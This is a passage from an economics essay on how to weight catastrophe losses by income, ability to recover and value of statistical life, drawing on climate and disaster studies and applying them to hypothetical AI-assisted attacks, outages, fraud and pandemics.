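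Researchers can also ask people directly. Freeman and Groom (2026) surveyed about 80 people, including academics and government officials, for *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury. The replies supported an η above 1, the value the Treasury uses to discount future benefits. Freeman and Groom also considered tax schedules, experiments and surveys of well-being, and found none decisive. They put the plausible range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25.

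Other recent choices of η range from about half that figure to somewhat above it. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) uses 1.6, the midpoint of a range from a recent meta-analysis. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 used 1.4. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, uses 1.3 for its income weights. Anthoff and Emmerling prefer 0.7 for comparisons between world regions.

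| Chosen by | η | Weight at one third of the reference income | Weight at one eighteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthoff and Emmerling | 0.7 | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| Freeman and Groom | 1.25 | 3.9 | 37 |
| UK government | 1.3 | 4.2 | 43 |
| Circular A-4 (2023) | 1.4 | 4.7 | 57 |
| Acland | 1.6 | 5.8 | 102 |

These figures differ partly because the methods measure different things. An insurance decision concerns one person's good and bad luck, while a tax schedule concerns how much a legislature takes from some citizens compared with others. The value of 0.7 is based partly on an estimate from rich countries' foreign aid, and Anthoff and Emmerling add that rich countries show less concern for the poor than a higher η would imply. They are right, but this is poor evidence about η, because governments may give little aid either because an extra dollar does only somewhat more good in a poor country or because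 their voters do not care very much about foreigners. Only the first reason would support a low η.

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that every method needs strong assumptions, so analysts must choose weights by judgement. That seems right, though it does not make every value equally reasonable. None of the values in the table is close to zero, the value at which an unweighted total would measure well-being.

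Some supporters also worry about very high weights. Acland fears a "tyranny of the poor", in which losses to people with very low incomes outweigh everyone else's, and therefore keeps all weights between 0.2 and 5. Those limits make no difference for about 85% of US households, but they would matter far more worldwide. At η = 1.4, a weight reaches 5 when income falls to just under a third of the reference, so a cap of 5 would give someone on a thirtieth of the US median almost the same weight as someone on a third of it.

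### The same weight across generations

Perhaps the best argument for income weights is that some governments already use them between generations. The UK Treasury's discount rate for future benefits includes the term η × g, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η is how strongly the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. The current rate assumes η = 1 and growth of 2% a year. After 35 years people would be twice as rich, and for that reason alone the Treasury would count a pound they receive as worth half a pound today. It is hard to see why being twice as rich should halve the weight on a person's gains in 35 years but not today.

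One way to resist this argument is to assume that people are less averse to inequality between regions than to inequality over time. Anthoff and Emmerling see no theoretical reason why the two aversions should be equal, and they cite a survey in which people disliked inequality between regions less. They therefore set inequality aversion at 1.5 over time and 0.7 between regions. This makes the weights smaller, but removing them would require a value of zero between regions.

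The other way is to base the discount rate on market returns, since money spent on a project could have earned interest elsewhere. Freeman and Groom found that UK government bonds yield about 2% a year after inflation, close to the 1.875% they calculate from the formula with η. A government that bases its rate on bond yields has not committed to any view about rich and poor. The argument from consistency is therefore strong against the UK Treasury, which bases its rate on well-being, but much weaker against a government that uses market rates.

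Freeman and Groom apply similar reasoning to disasters. They recommend a discount rate of 3% for most public projects but only 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which bring their largest benefits when the whole economy is doing badly. At 3%, preventing a £100 million loss 30 years from now is worth £41 million today, and at 1.5% it is worth £64 million. The lower rate gives the benefit more weight because it would arrive when people are poorer, just as an income weight gives more weight to losses that fall on people who are already poor.

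### An eightfold increase in the cost of carbon

Climate economists have tested how income weights change an official estimate. In late 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency set the social cost of carbon at $190 a tonne, more than three times the previous figure, largely because it had lowered the discount rate from 3% to 2%. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) then calculated the effect of also applying the weights in the new Circular A-4.

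Prest and colleagues used the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), one of the three models behind the $190 figure. GIVE projects population, income and emissions, calculates the resulting warming and sea-level rise, and puts a dollar value on four kinds of damage: lower farm output, deaths from heat, changes in energy use in buildings, and coastal losses. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. They gave each country a single weight, calculated from its income per person relative to that of the US, with η = 1.4.

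The weights multiplied the social cost of carbon by nearly eight. The dollar figure also depends on the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less someone's well-being counts merely because they live later. The weighted cost was more than $1,300 a tonne at a rate of 0.1% and $400 at 1.5%. The factor of eight compares weighted and unweighted results with the same time preference and the same treatment of risk and growth, so it isolates the effect of the weights. It hardly changes with time preference, but it changes a lot with η. Values of η between 1 and 1.5 give a factor of about 4 to 10, and η = 2 gives more than 25.

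The effect is so large because roughly 90% of the world's people have incomes below the US median, and most of the harm from climate change falls outside the United States. Nearly all the weights are therefore above one. In an analysis confined to the United States, half the population would have weights above one and half below, and much of the effect would cancel out.

Two facts should lower confidence in the number eight. In the original, unweighted version of GIVE, 49% of the damage came from deaths caused by heat, so the weights act largely on the value of lives in poor countries, which is itself disputed. Prest and colleagues point out that Germany found a similar increase when it adopted weights, but this is weaker confirmation than it sounds because David Anthoff, one of the co-authors, produced the estimates behind Germany's earlier figures, using an older model called FUND, and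 later adapted GIVE for the current ones.

The factor would not apply to AI, because it depends on who bears the losses. If an AI-assisted attack mainly destroyed the savings of Americans with above-median incomes, US weights would reduce the total.

### Why the weighted cost falls before it rises

Prest and colleagues found that the weighted cost of carbon follows a U-shaped curve as η rises, falling at first and then climbing steeply. A made-up example with two kinds of damage produces the same shape. One tonne of emissions causes $300 of damage to people in the distant future who are four times as rich as the reference person today, and $100 of damage to people who are half as rich as the reference person. The example assumes no pure time preference.

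| η | Damage to richer people | Damage to poorer people | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 | $100 | $400 |
| 0.5 | $150 | $141 | $291 |
| 1 | $75 | $200 | $275 |
| 1.5 | $38 | $283 | $320 |
| 2 | $19 | $400 | $419 |

As η rises from zero, the larger damage shrinks faster than the smaller one grows, so the total falls. By η = 1, little of the larger damage remains, while the smaller one keeps growing at an increasing rate. In the full model, η also sets the extra weight given to uncertain outcomes, because this one parameter represents aversion to risk, to inequality over time and to inequality between countries.

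Anthoff and Emmerling held η at 1.5 for comparisons over time and varied it only for comparisons between regions. The U-shape disappeared, and with the United States as the reference, the social cost of carbon kept rising as the regional value of η increased.

For most AI scenarios, the curve should look more like this rising one. A cyberattack or a pandemic does much of its damage within a few years, before growth has made the victims noticeably richer. If the victims are poorer than the reference person, a higher η therefore raises the weighted loss. The curve could still fall at low values of η for harm that lasts for generations, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.

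### Choosing the reference income

In *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found that weighted estimates differ by two orders of magnitude depending on whose income gets a weight of one. This sounds like a fatal defect, since nobody could use a method that might give either $10 or $1,000 for the same tonne of carbon. But the algebra shows that it is more like the difference between measuring in metres and measuring in centimetres. If each person i has income yᵢ and loses Lᵢ, the weighted total is

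Σ Lᵢ × (yᵢ / r)^(−η) = r^η × Σ Lᵢ × yᵢ^(−η)

The reference income r appears only in the factor outside the sum. If η = 1, replacing r with an income one hundredth as large divides every total by 100. With η = 1.4, an income one 27th as large has the same effect.

The factor set by the reference income cancels when an analyst applies the same weighting formula to costs and benefits. Suppose η = 1 and a security rule costs people who earn $40,000 $3 million and prevents $1 million of losses among people who earn $10,000. With $40,000 as the reference income, the weighted benefits are $4 million and the weighted costs are $3 million. With $10,000 as the reference income, the benefits are $1 million and the costs are $750,000. The rule passes both times, with the same benefit-cost ratio of 4 to 3.

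An analyst who weights the losses but leaves the costs in ordinary dollars can reach the wrong answer. With the lower reference income, that analyst would compare $1 million of benefits with $3 million of costs and reject the rule. With the higher one, the mistake would not matter, because the people who pay happen to earn the reference income and so have a weight of one. That is why Prest and colleagues use US income to judge US climate policy and the German agency uses German income. A figure based on US income is of very little use to a government in Kenya deciding whether its own citizens should pay for a precaution, unless the government converts the figure first.

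AI risk estimates usually don't compare losses with costs, so the reference income used in the weighting does not cancel out. If a modeller reported a weighted loss of $1 billion, readers could not tell whether the event met California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, because the law counts ordinary dollars. They could compare it with another modeller's weighted loss only if both had used the same reference income.

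### Country averages and household incomes

Prest and colleagues gave everyone in a country the same weight, as though a banker in Lagos and a street trader had the same income. The error this causes can go in either direction. Take a country with two equally large groups, one earning $5,000 per person and the other $15,000, so that the average is $10,000. With η = 1 and a reference income of $40,000, the weights are 8 for the poorer group, 2.7 for the richer one and 4 at the national average. A disaster costs the country $2 million, which the groups could share in several ways:

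| How the loss falls | Poorer group loses | Richer group loses | Weighted by group | Weighted by national average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dollars per person | $1 million | $1 million | $10.7 million | $8 million |
| Same share of income | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Richer people lose a larger share | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | $6.4 million | $8 million |

The national average gives the right answer only in the middle row. It is too low when everyone loses the same number of dollars and too high when the rich lose a larger share of their income.

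Anthoff and Emmerling worked out the general rule and applied it to two climate models, FUND and RICE, which divide the world into 16 and 12 regions. They assumed that incomes within a region follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation with many modest incomes and a few very high ones, and that damage is proportional to income raised to a power α. When α is 1, everyone loses the same share of income. If a single η covers both time and regions, detail within regions makes no difference when α equals (η + 1)/2. Finer data lower the result when α is above that value and raise it when α is below.

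With their preferred values, 0.7 for inequality between regions and α = 1, finer data lowered the result slightly:

| Social cost of carbon, per tonne | FUND | RICE |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | $3.0 | $15.7 |
| Weights by region | $7.6 | $41.2 |
| Weights by country within each region | $7.0 | $39.5 |

Weights by region therefore multiplied the cost by about 2.5, and the extra detail reversed a small part of that increase. Two papers Anthoff wrote with other co-authors suggest that finer data can raise the result instead. Anthoff and colleagues found that estimates can more than double when analysts use national instead of regional data, depending on how they assume income is distributed within each region. Prest and colleagues think that weights within countries would probably raise their result further. One likely reason is the value of η, which they set at 1.4. By the rule above, if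 everyone loses the same share of income, finer data raise the result whenever η is above 1. Anthoff and Emmerling's country-level version also leaves out differences between households within each country.

Household data also cause problems, as Acland found in US practice. Agencies usually sort people into income bands, such as $20,000 to $50,000, and give each band the weight for its midpoint income. This understates the band's average weight, because weights rise faster below the midpoint than they fall above it. With η = 1 and a reference income of $80,000, the midpoint weight in that band is 2.29, while the true average is 2.44 if people are spread evenly across it. Acland recommends averaging the midpoint weight with the mean of the weights at the two ends. That gives 2.54, which is slightly too high but closer to the true average.

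Using income before taxes and benefits causes the opposite error for the poor, making them look poorer than they are and inflating their weights. Household size matters too, because $40,000 goes further for one person than for a family of five. Acland prefers to calculate a weight for every household in a large survey, using a sample that resembles the people a policy would affect. Few surveys record the policy's effect on each household, so analysts still have to find a proxy for it.

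Analysts therefore first need to find out how losses from an AI catastrophe would vary with income. If an attack wiped out bank balances and investments, richer households would probably lose a larger share of their income, and country averages would overstate the weighted loss. If it cut off electricity or food deliveries and each household had to spend a similar amount to cope, country averages would understate the weighted loss.

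### What governments have done with weights

Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, has recommended income weights for climate damage since the first edition of its handbook in 2007. The current edition recommends a value of €990 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 if future generations' well-being counts as much as that of people today, and €345 if future well-being is discounted by 1% a year. The corresponding values in the agency's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2024) were €880 and €300. *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the agency's English summary, explains that the weights treat all the damage as though it happened in Germany, or as though the whole world had German incomes. They ignore differences in income among Germans.

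The UK's Green Book calculates a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income, both adjusted for household size, and raising the result to the power 1.3. Officials who use the formula must show the weighted figures beside the unweighted ones. The formula compares British households with one another, and the guidance defines social value as the value a proposal brings to UK residents.

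The UK has encouraged weights since 2003, and US officials have cited its method as a precedent, but British officials have seldom used weights for regulation. In *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) searched 907 analyses of policies proposed in the United States, the UK and the European Union from 2016 to 2020. Only five used weights. All five were among the 489 British analyses, and most concerned policies that moved income between rich and poor. The sample generally left out spending programmes, which are the Green Book's main subject, so officials may have used weights more often for those.

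The UK government has been re-examining the method in 2026. In May, the Department for Transport published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), which reviews a way of applying weights to transport projects and considers what happens when benefits pass to other people, as when a new railway line raises rents. In a non-binding report in June, Freeman and Groom recommended that the Treasury replace its two values of η, 1 for discounting and 1.3 for income weights, with 1.25 for both.

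In the United States, official support for weights lasted little more than a year. The final Circular A-4 of November 2023 let agencies use weights, provided they applied them to every cost and benefit. An agency could present the weighted result as its main one or as a check on an unweighted one. Acland worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024 and took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

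The Trump administration then revoked the circular, in January 2025 according to Robinson (2025), *Guidance Is Not Enough*, or in February according to Dudley (2025), *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*. The administration may have ordered the change in January and the budget office carried it out in February. Agencies went back to the 2003 version, which encourages them to describe who gains and who loses but does not mention weights. Robinson noted in May 2025 that a similar revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, was still in force.

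### Whose losses count

Before choosing η, an analyst has to decide who has standing. Prest and colleagues distinguish three ways for a US agency to treat losses to people abroad: ignore them, count them dollar for dollar, or weight them by income. They write that counting these losses dollar for dollar instead of ignoring them can change the social cost of carbon by a factor of ten, and that adding income weights can matter about as much.

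The made-up attack on a payment network, which cost a richer country $700 million and a poorer one $300 million, shows the range of answers a regulator in the richer country could give. With η = 1 and a reference income of $40,000:

| Whose losses count | Weights | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Own residents | Income weights | $500 million |
| Own residents | None | $700 million |
| Everyone | None | $1 billion |
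| Everyone | Income weights | $2.9 billion |

The lowest and highest figures use the same income weights. A government can therefore care a lot about inequality among its own citizens and still give the poorest victims no weight.

Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, object that earlier weighting schemes do not value a country's own losses at that country's own values. Some of those schemes weighted losses relative to average world income. US output per person was about 3.6 times the world average in 2014, so with η = 1 a dollar lost by a typical American would count as 28 cents. A US government that compared losses weighted this way with costs in ordinary dollars would protect its own citizens too little.

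Anthoff and Tol propose four viewpoints a national government could take. Broadly, under *sovereignty* it considers only what happens at home, and under *altruism* it cares about the well-being of people abroad. As a *good neighbour* it takes responsibility for harm it causes abroad, and under *compensation* it is liable to pay for that harm. They found that the choice radically changes the social cost of carbon. No one seems to have done this calculation for AI, but the institutions that deal with AI risk have different reasons for choosing among the four.

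A national AI regulator has most reason to start from sovereignty, because its powers come from a national legislature and its budget from national taxpayers. That approach would still count foreign losses that hurt residents, for instance through a collapse in trade. The case for acting as a good neighbour is strongest when a company under the regulator's authority causes the harm. A government that wants other countries to restrain their AI developers will struggle to persuade them if it ignores the damage its own developers do abroad. At a minimum, the regulator could publish foreign losses in ordinary dollars beside the domestic total.

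Victims in many countries might sue an AI developer, so to decide how much insurance to buy, it needs to know what it could owe in ordinary dollars, without weights. That figure is a poor guide to how safe its models should be, because victims in countries with weak courts may never collect anything. A developer that considered only its likely payouts would have the least reason to protect the people whom a loss would hurt most. Several developers say they build AI for the benefit of humanity, which gives them reason to take the altruistic view and weight everyone's losses by income when they decide whether to release a model.

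Nobody is a foreigner to an international body, so sovereignty gives it no reason to favor some people over others. If its members give it the task of protecting people everywhere, it has reason to give everyone standing and to weight their losses by income, with average world income as a convenient reference. Its richest members might object, since a dollar lost by a typical American would again count as 28 cents and they would probably pay most of the bills. They might accept a lower η more readily than an analysis that left out other members' citizens.

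## The case for weighting by ability to cope and recover

An income weight treats two people with the same income alike, even if one has a year's savings and the other has debts. World Bank economists Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017) argue in *Unbreakable* that this leaves out much of a disaster's harm, which also depends on whether people can borrow, whether relatives or the government send money, and how long rebuilding takes. They model what happens to a household's consumption after the disaster, rather than just multiplying each loss by a weight.

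The result is a well-being loss, the uniform fall in national consumption that would hurt as much as the disaster. A country's socio-economic resilience is its asset losses divided by its well-being losses. If resilience is 50%, destroying $1 of property hurts as much as a $2 cut in national consumption shared by everyone.

### From a destroyed asset to a well-being loss

Walsh and Hallegatte (2020), in *Measuring Natural Risks in the Philippines*, describe a detailed version of the model. They start with the asset losses that an ordinary catastrophe model predicts for a region and divide them among the households in a national survey. Each household's loss depends on how much it owns and how fragile its home is. A disaster destroys about 70% of a family's assets if they live in a makeshift house, and 14% if they live in a brick or concrete one.

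The next step is lost income. A herder who loses three of ten goats loses 30% of the income from the herd. Pensions, welfare payments and money from relatives fall much less, because the model treats them as coming from a pool that the whole country pays into. The household also has to replace what it owned, using money it would otherwise have spent on food, school or medicine. Savings and aid cover part of the gap:

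consumption loss = lost income + rebuilding costs − savings and aid spent

Households that rebuild quickly restore their income sooner but have to cut their spending more. Walsh and Hallegatte assume that each household picks the rebuilding speed that does it the least harm over ten years, while staying above subsistence if it can. In their simulation of a once-in-50-years hurricane, most households in Metro Manila recover within two or three years, but many in Bicol, a much poorer region, need more than five.

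These steps give the household's consumption in each week after the disaster. Walsh and Hallegatte then use the utility function behind income weights, here with η = 1.5, to convert this consumption into a loss of well-being. Because the calculation uses the whole utility function, it also works for large losses. They convert the loss of well-being back into dollars, using the national average income as the reference.

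### Two households that lose $1,000

Suppose average income in a country is $4,000 and two households each live on $2,000 a year. A flood destroys $1,000 of each household's tools and equipment, which had been bringing in $200 a year. The first household has savings and replaces everything at an even pace over one year. The second has no savings and takes three years.

| | With savings | Without savings |
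|---|---|---|
| Assets lost | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Income lost while rebuilding | $100 | $300 |
| Total cost to the household | $1,100 | $1,300 |
| Well-being loss, in the household's own dollars | $1,100 | $1,565 |
| Well-being loss, in average-income dollars | $3,110 | $4,430 |

The first household keeps its consumption steady and refills its savings slowly in later years, so each dollar it spends lowers its well-being by about a dollar's worth. The second has to cut its spending by $500 in the first year, $433 in the second and $367 in the third. These cuts are big for someone on $2,000, and at η = 1.5 they hurt as much as losing $1,565 in small amounts. The last row shows the well-being losses multiplied by 2.83, the income weight for someone on half the average income. Applying that weight to the asset loss alone would have given $2,830 for both households.

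The second household could have rebuilt in one year, but it would have had to live on $900, and its well-being loss would have been $1,960. Taking ten years would have cost it $2,180, mostly because it would have gone without the income for so long. Three years is close to the best it can do. (These figures ignore discounting, which would lower the later losses somewhat.)

### Estimates for floods, storms and earthquakes

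Hallegatte and colleagues first tried the method on the 2005 floods in Mumbai. The floods destroyed 35 billion rupees of assets, and people cut their consumption by 39 billion. The well-being loss was about 60 billion, partly because poor households were 71% more likely than average to have water in their homes and lost about 60% more relative to their wealth.

They then applied a simpler version to 117 countries, dividing each population into the poorest fifth and everyone else. In a United Nations catastrophe model, floods, windstorms, earthquakes and tsunamis caused asset losses of $327 billion a year. They estimated the resulting well-being losses at $520 billion a year. The poorest fifth suffered 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the well-being losses.

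Later studies with finer data found a larger gap between assets and well-being, but a smaller share for the poorest fifth:

| Study | Coverage | Well-being loss per $1 of assets | Poorest fifth's share of asset losses | Poorest fifth's share of well-being losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallegatte and colleagues | 117 countries, two income groups each | $1.60 | 11% | 47% |
| Walsh and Hallegatte | Philippines, household survey | $2.70 | 9% | 31% |
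| Middelanis and colleagues | 132 countries, five income groups each | $2.00 | 9% | 33% |

The last row comes from Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues (2025), in *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters*, who updated the worldwide estimate.

The choice of measure changes which places look most in need of protection. In the Philippines, Metro Manila loses more household assets each year than Bicol ($307 million against $114 million), but Bicol has the larger well-being loss ($605 million against $506 million). Regional averages can also hide many of the people at risk, since resilience is 61% for Metro Manila as a whole but only 17% for its poorest fifth.

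The worldwide total of $520 billion is a sum of country figures, each of which uses that country's own average income as the reference. It therefore adds dollars that are worth more to an average person in Niger than to one in Denmark, and accounts for inequality within countries but not between them. To reflect both in a worldwide AI estimate, analysts would have to convert each country's result to a common reference income before adding them up.

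### What makes a country resilient

Rich countries tend to cope better with losses. Middelanis and colleagues found that a dollar of asset losses does 67% more damage to well-being in low-income countries than in high-income ones, and that recovery takes 56% longer. Resilience is about 0.9 percentage points higher in a country with 10% higher output per person. But they attribute the difference to things that usually come with higher income, such as formal jobs, access to banks and wider social protection, rather than to income itself.

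Part of that finding follows from the arithmetic. If everyone's income, savings and property doubled, the well-being loss and the asset loss would both double, so resilience would stay the same except for people near subsistence. The finding is therefore compatible with a $1,000 loss hurting more in a poor country than in a rich one. It also means that average income is only a rough guide to how well people recover. Brazil and Colombia have similar output per person, about $19,000 and $18,300, but Middelanis and colleagues put resilience at 51% in Brazil and 31% in Colombia.

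A follow-up asks how governments should spend money on recovery. Middelanis, Jafino and Kawasoe (2026), in *Coverage or Intensity of Support*, modelled 131 countries and included more frequent disasters than the 2025 study. They estimate annual asset damage at $589 billion and well-being losses at $1,143 billion. They then compared two ways of spending roughly the same amount on cash payments to disaster victims:

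| Who receives money | Payment, as a share of the poorest fifth's average damage | Consumption losses avoided | Well-being losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims in the poorest fifth | 50% | $17 billion | $157 billion |
| All victims | 10% | $24 billion | $74 billion |

Generous payments to a few people raise well-being more than small payments to everybody, but raise total consumption less. The simulation assumes that officials know exactly who is poor and who suffered damage, and that finding out costs nothing. Real programmes make mistakes about both, which would weaken the case for concentrating payments on a few people.

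One of the method's main advantages is that it can value help given after a disaster. A cash payment doesn't save any buildings, so a model that counts only asset losses assigns it no benefit. Walsh and Hallegatte simulated payments after a severe hurricane in the Eastern Visayas and found that $187 million of aid avoided $916 million of well-being losses. Across all disasters in the Philippines, the ratio of benefits to costs was only 1.3, because flat payments sometimes move money from poor taxpayers to richer victims.

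Weighting by ability to cope and recover gives a country less priority for protection if it has built a decent safety net, because its citizens would lose less well-being. One might object that this penalises good government, but it is the right result when deciding where the next dollar of protection does most good. It would be a bad basis for liability, because a company would owe less for the same damage where the victims' government had prepared better.

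### Long outages and mass fraud

An AI-assisted attack might cut off power or payments for months without damaging any buildings. Households would lose income but have nothing to rebuild, and they couldn't choose how fast to recover, because that would depend on the utility's backup systems and on how many people in the country could repair them. An analyst using the model would have to replace the household's choice of rebuilding speed with an estimate of how long the outage lasts.

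Timing also matters for outages. Suppose an outage costs the household without savings $250 by halving its income for three months. If the analyst spreads the loss over a year, it hurts as much as losing $276 in small amounts. If the household has to live on half its income for those three months, it hurts as much as losing $414 in small amounts. If income and spending fell to zero, the formula would give an infinite loss, so the analyst would need to assume some minimum of food and aid.

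*Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) covers studies that use measures such as how long an outage a household can tolerate before it suffers hardship. Such measures are more useful for modeling AI outages than house values are. *Understanding the Loss in Community Resilience due to Hurricanes using Facebook Data* (2023) found that communities with lower median incomes lost more resilience, and it recommends restoring power faster to help them recover. But hurricanes also flood homes and block roads, so this evidence can't isolate the effect of an outage alone.

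Mass fraud differs again because it takes the savings people would use to cope with other disasters. If thieves steal $1,000 from the household with savings, its immediate well-being loss is about $1,000 in its own dollars. If the flood then comes before the household has rebuilt its savings, it costs them $1,565 instead of $1,100. Walsh and Hallegatte treat disasters as independent events that never overlap, so their model would leave out this extra $465. The omission could matter a lot for a campaign of attacks that drained accounts and then shut down services.

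Compensation works better for fraud than for floods. A family that gets its stolen savings back the next day has lost very little, but one that gets the full price of its house the day after a flood still has to live somewhere while builders replace it. Even for fraud, repayment after two years of court proceedings is worth much less, since the family may already have sold its tools or taken a child out of school.

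Some strengths that help people recover from one kind of disaster can become weaknesses in another. *Ex-Post Coping Responses and Post-Disaster Resilience*, a survey of households in one Nepalese district after the 2015 earthquake, found that access to finance and chances to adjust one's work made economic recovery more likely. Access to finance helps much less when the disaster is an attack on the banks. A family that keeps cash at home may then do better than a neighbour whose wages, savings and shopping all depend on a phone. An analyst therefore can't assume that a country is as resilient to every AI scenario as it is to floods.

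The World Bank's data would cover some of what an AI version needs:

| Input | Available for natural disasters | Needed for outages and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and access to money | Worldwide survey | The same, plus whether people could still reach their accounts |
| Public support and money from relatives | Data for 85 of 132 countries | The same, plus who refunds stolen money and how fast |
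| Loss per household | Catastrophe models and data on housing | Income or savings lost by each household |
| Recovery time | Calculated from income, savings and damage | Backup systems, spare parts and repair staff |

Middelanis and colleagues list 19 datasets for the 2025 model, and none of them records backup systems, repair skills or refund rules. An analyst could start with the data on savings and public support and treat outage length and refund speed as uncertain inputs, much as SaferAI does when it asks experts for ranges.

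### Counting the same weakness twice

The World Bank's measure already contains income weights, which Walsh and Hallegatte point out are implicitly set by its η. Applying a second income weight to the well-being losses would raise the loss of the household without savings from $4,430 to about $12,500, which is the same as raising η from 1.5 to 3 for the income part of the calculation.

The example also shows how to keep the income weight separate from the adjustment for recovery. The household's $4,430 is its $1,000 asset loss times 2.83 for its low income, times 1.565 for its slow recovery. An analyst who wants income weights alone can stop at $2,830. The analyst can also convert the result to another reference income. If the worldwide reference were $16,000, the analyst would multiply the $4,430 by 8, the weight for a country with an average income of $4,000. That would not count the household's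 poverty twice, because it only replaces the national reference with a worldwide one.

Another overlap, inside η itself, is harder to remove. Suppose an economist estimates η from surveys of life satisfaction and finds that an extra dollar matters a great deal to the poor. Some of that effect may exist because poor people have no savings and fear the next bad month. Adding a separate factor for missing savings would then count part of the effect twice. This overlap is a reason to prefer a lower η when the model also simulates recovery, though nobody seems to have measured how large it is.

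The vulnerability function can cause double counting too. A fragile house raises the asset loss, so an analyst who then adds poor housing to a measure of coping capacity counts it twice. The same could happen with backup generators in a model of AI catastrophe losses. If the damage estimate already includes longer outages for hospitals without generators, their lack of generators shouldn't also raise the weight on each day of outage. The World Bank's step-by-step structure helps because it makes clear where each feature belongs. Generators affect how long the power is off, and savings affect how badly people suffer during the outage.

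Middelanis and colleagues found almost no correlation between countries' resilience and their expected asset losses as a share of output. This is mildly reassuring, since a resilience measure that mostly repeated the physical damage would be correlated with those losses. Double counting could still occur among households, because those with bad housing often have little savings too.

### Composite indices and missing data

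Many measures of coping capacity are much cruder than a simulation. Their designers choose a set of indicators, score each one and combine the scores. Suppose one town scores 8 out of 10 for savings and 2 for backup power, while another scores 3 and 8. If savings make up 70% of the index, the first town ranks higher, by 6.2 to 4.5. If backup power makes up 70%, the second ranks higher, by 6.5 to 3.8. The ranking depends on the weights, and the designer can't work out the right weights from the scores alone.

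Overlapping indicators make this worse. *A value-focused thinking approach to measure community resilience* (2024) has a hierarchy of objectives that includes income losses of socially vulnerable residents, income losses of other residents, and uninsured residential losses. A poor family without insurance could appear under two of the three. Listing vulnerable residents separately helps show who suffers, but an analyst who adds the entries together must justify each weight.

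Defenders of weighting by coping capacity can reply that this is a problem with indices rather than with the idea. In the World Bank model, savings matter to the extent that they prevent cuts in consumption, so nobody has to decide that they deserve 30% of a score. Another option is to learn from past disasters. *Identifying the Vulnerable to Poverty from Natural Disasters* uses a wind model and studies of how past disasters affected households to identify which families in the Philippines a typhoon could push into poverty. I would be less confident about doing this for AI catastrophes, which have no comparable record.

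The simulation also depends on judgments, though. Hallegatte and colleagues call η = 1.5 a normative choice, and the assumption that each household finds its ideal rebuilding speed is optimistic for people who have just lost their home. Estimates have also changed a lot between versions. Hallegatte and colleagues put the resilience of the Philippines at 69%, according to *How Well Do Countries Cope with Losses Due to Natural Disasters*, a summary from the country's science department (DOST). Walsh and Hallegatte got 37%, and the 2025 model gives 55%. Walsh and Hallegatte attribute their lower figure to using the full household survey and simulating rebuilding.

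Gaps in the data are another reason for caution. Tajikistan ranks as the most resilient of the 132 countries in the 2025 results, at 77%, just ahead of Norway. Middelanis and colleagues had no direct figure for the share of Tajik income that comes from transfers, so they estimated it from a regression. Tajikistan may cope well, since many families there receive money from relatives abroad, but few people would rank it above Norway on this evidence. According to the researchers' data package, some of the underlying files are not public, including the one showing which income groups disasters hit.

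The usual reply is that rankings are less sensitive to uncertain inputs than exact numbers are. When Hallegatte and colleagues varied the uncertain inputs for Mumbai by a third in each direction, the ranking of the policies they compared did not change. In all three studies, the poorest fifth bears a far larger share of well-being losses than of asset losses. But the studies share an author and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

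Payment records could provide a more independent check. Alfaro Martínez, Murillo Arias and Kirkpatrick (2016), in *Measuring Economic Resilience to Natural Disasters with Big Economic Transaction Data*, used card payments and cash withdrawals to track recovery after Hurricane Odile hit Mexico in 2014. Activity took between 2 and 40 days to return to normal, depending on the place, and it returned sooner for account holders with lower incomes. This seems to contradict the World Bank's picture, but poor people may be unable to put off buying food, and the records miss anyone without an account. Spending can also return to normal long before a family has replaced what it lost. An attack on the payment system would stop the records, so researchers would need household surveys to find out who was going without.

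## How to count deaths in rich and poor countries

To add deaths to losses of savings and property, analysts must put a monetary value on each death. They usually use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is lower where people have less money to spend on safety.

Suppose people in a country with an average income of $50,000 would each give up 2% of a year's income, or $1,000, to cut their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Their VSL is $10 million. If people in a country with an average income of $5,000 would also give up 2%, or $100, their VSL is $1 million. An analyst who uses each country's own VSL then counts ten deaths in the poorer country as equal to one in the richer.

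The alternatives are to use one VSL for everyone or to count deaths without pricing them. Suppose these two countries make up the whole world, the poorer one has four times as many people, and an engineered pandemic kills 1,000 people in the richer country and 4,000 in the poorer one.

| Rule | Richer country | Poorer country | Total | Poorer country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's own VSL | $10 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion | 29% |
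| One VSL at the world average ($2.8 million) | $2.8 billion | $11.2 billion | $14 billion | 80% |
| One VSL at the richer country's level ($10 million) | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion | 80% |
| Count of deaths | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80% |

The total is $14 billion whether we use each country's own VSL or the world average, because the pandemic kills the same fraction of people in both countries. If all 5,000 victims lived in the poorer country, the total would be $5 billion using that country's VSL and still $14 billion using the world average.

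### The dispute over the 1995 climate report

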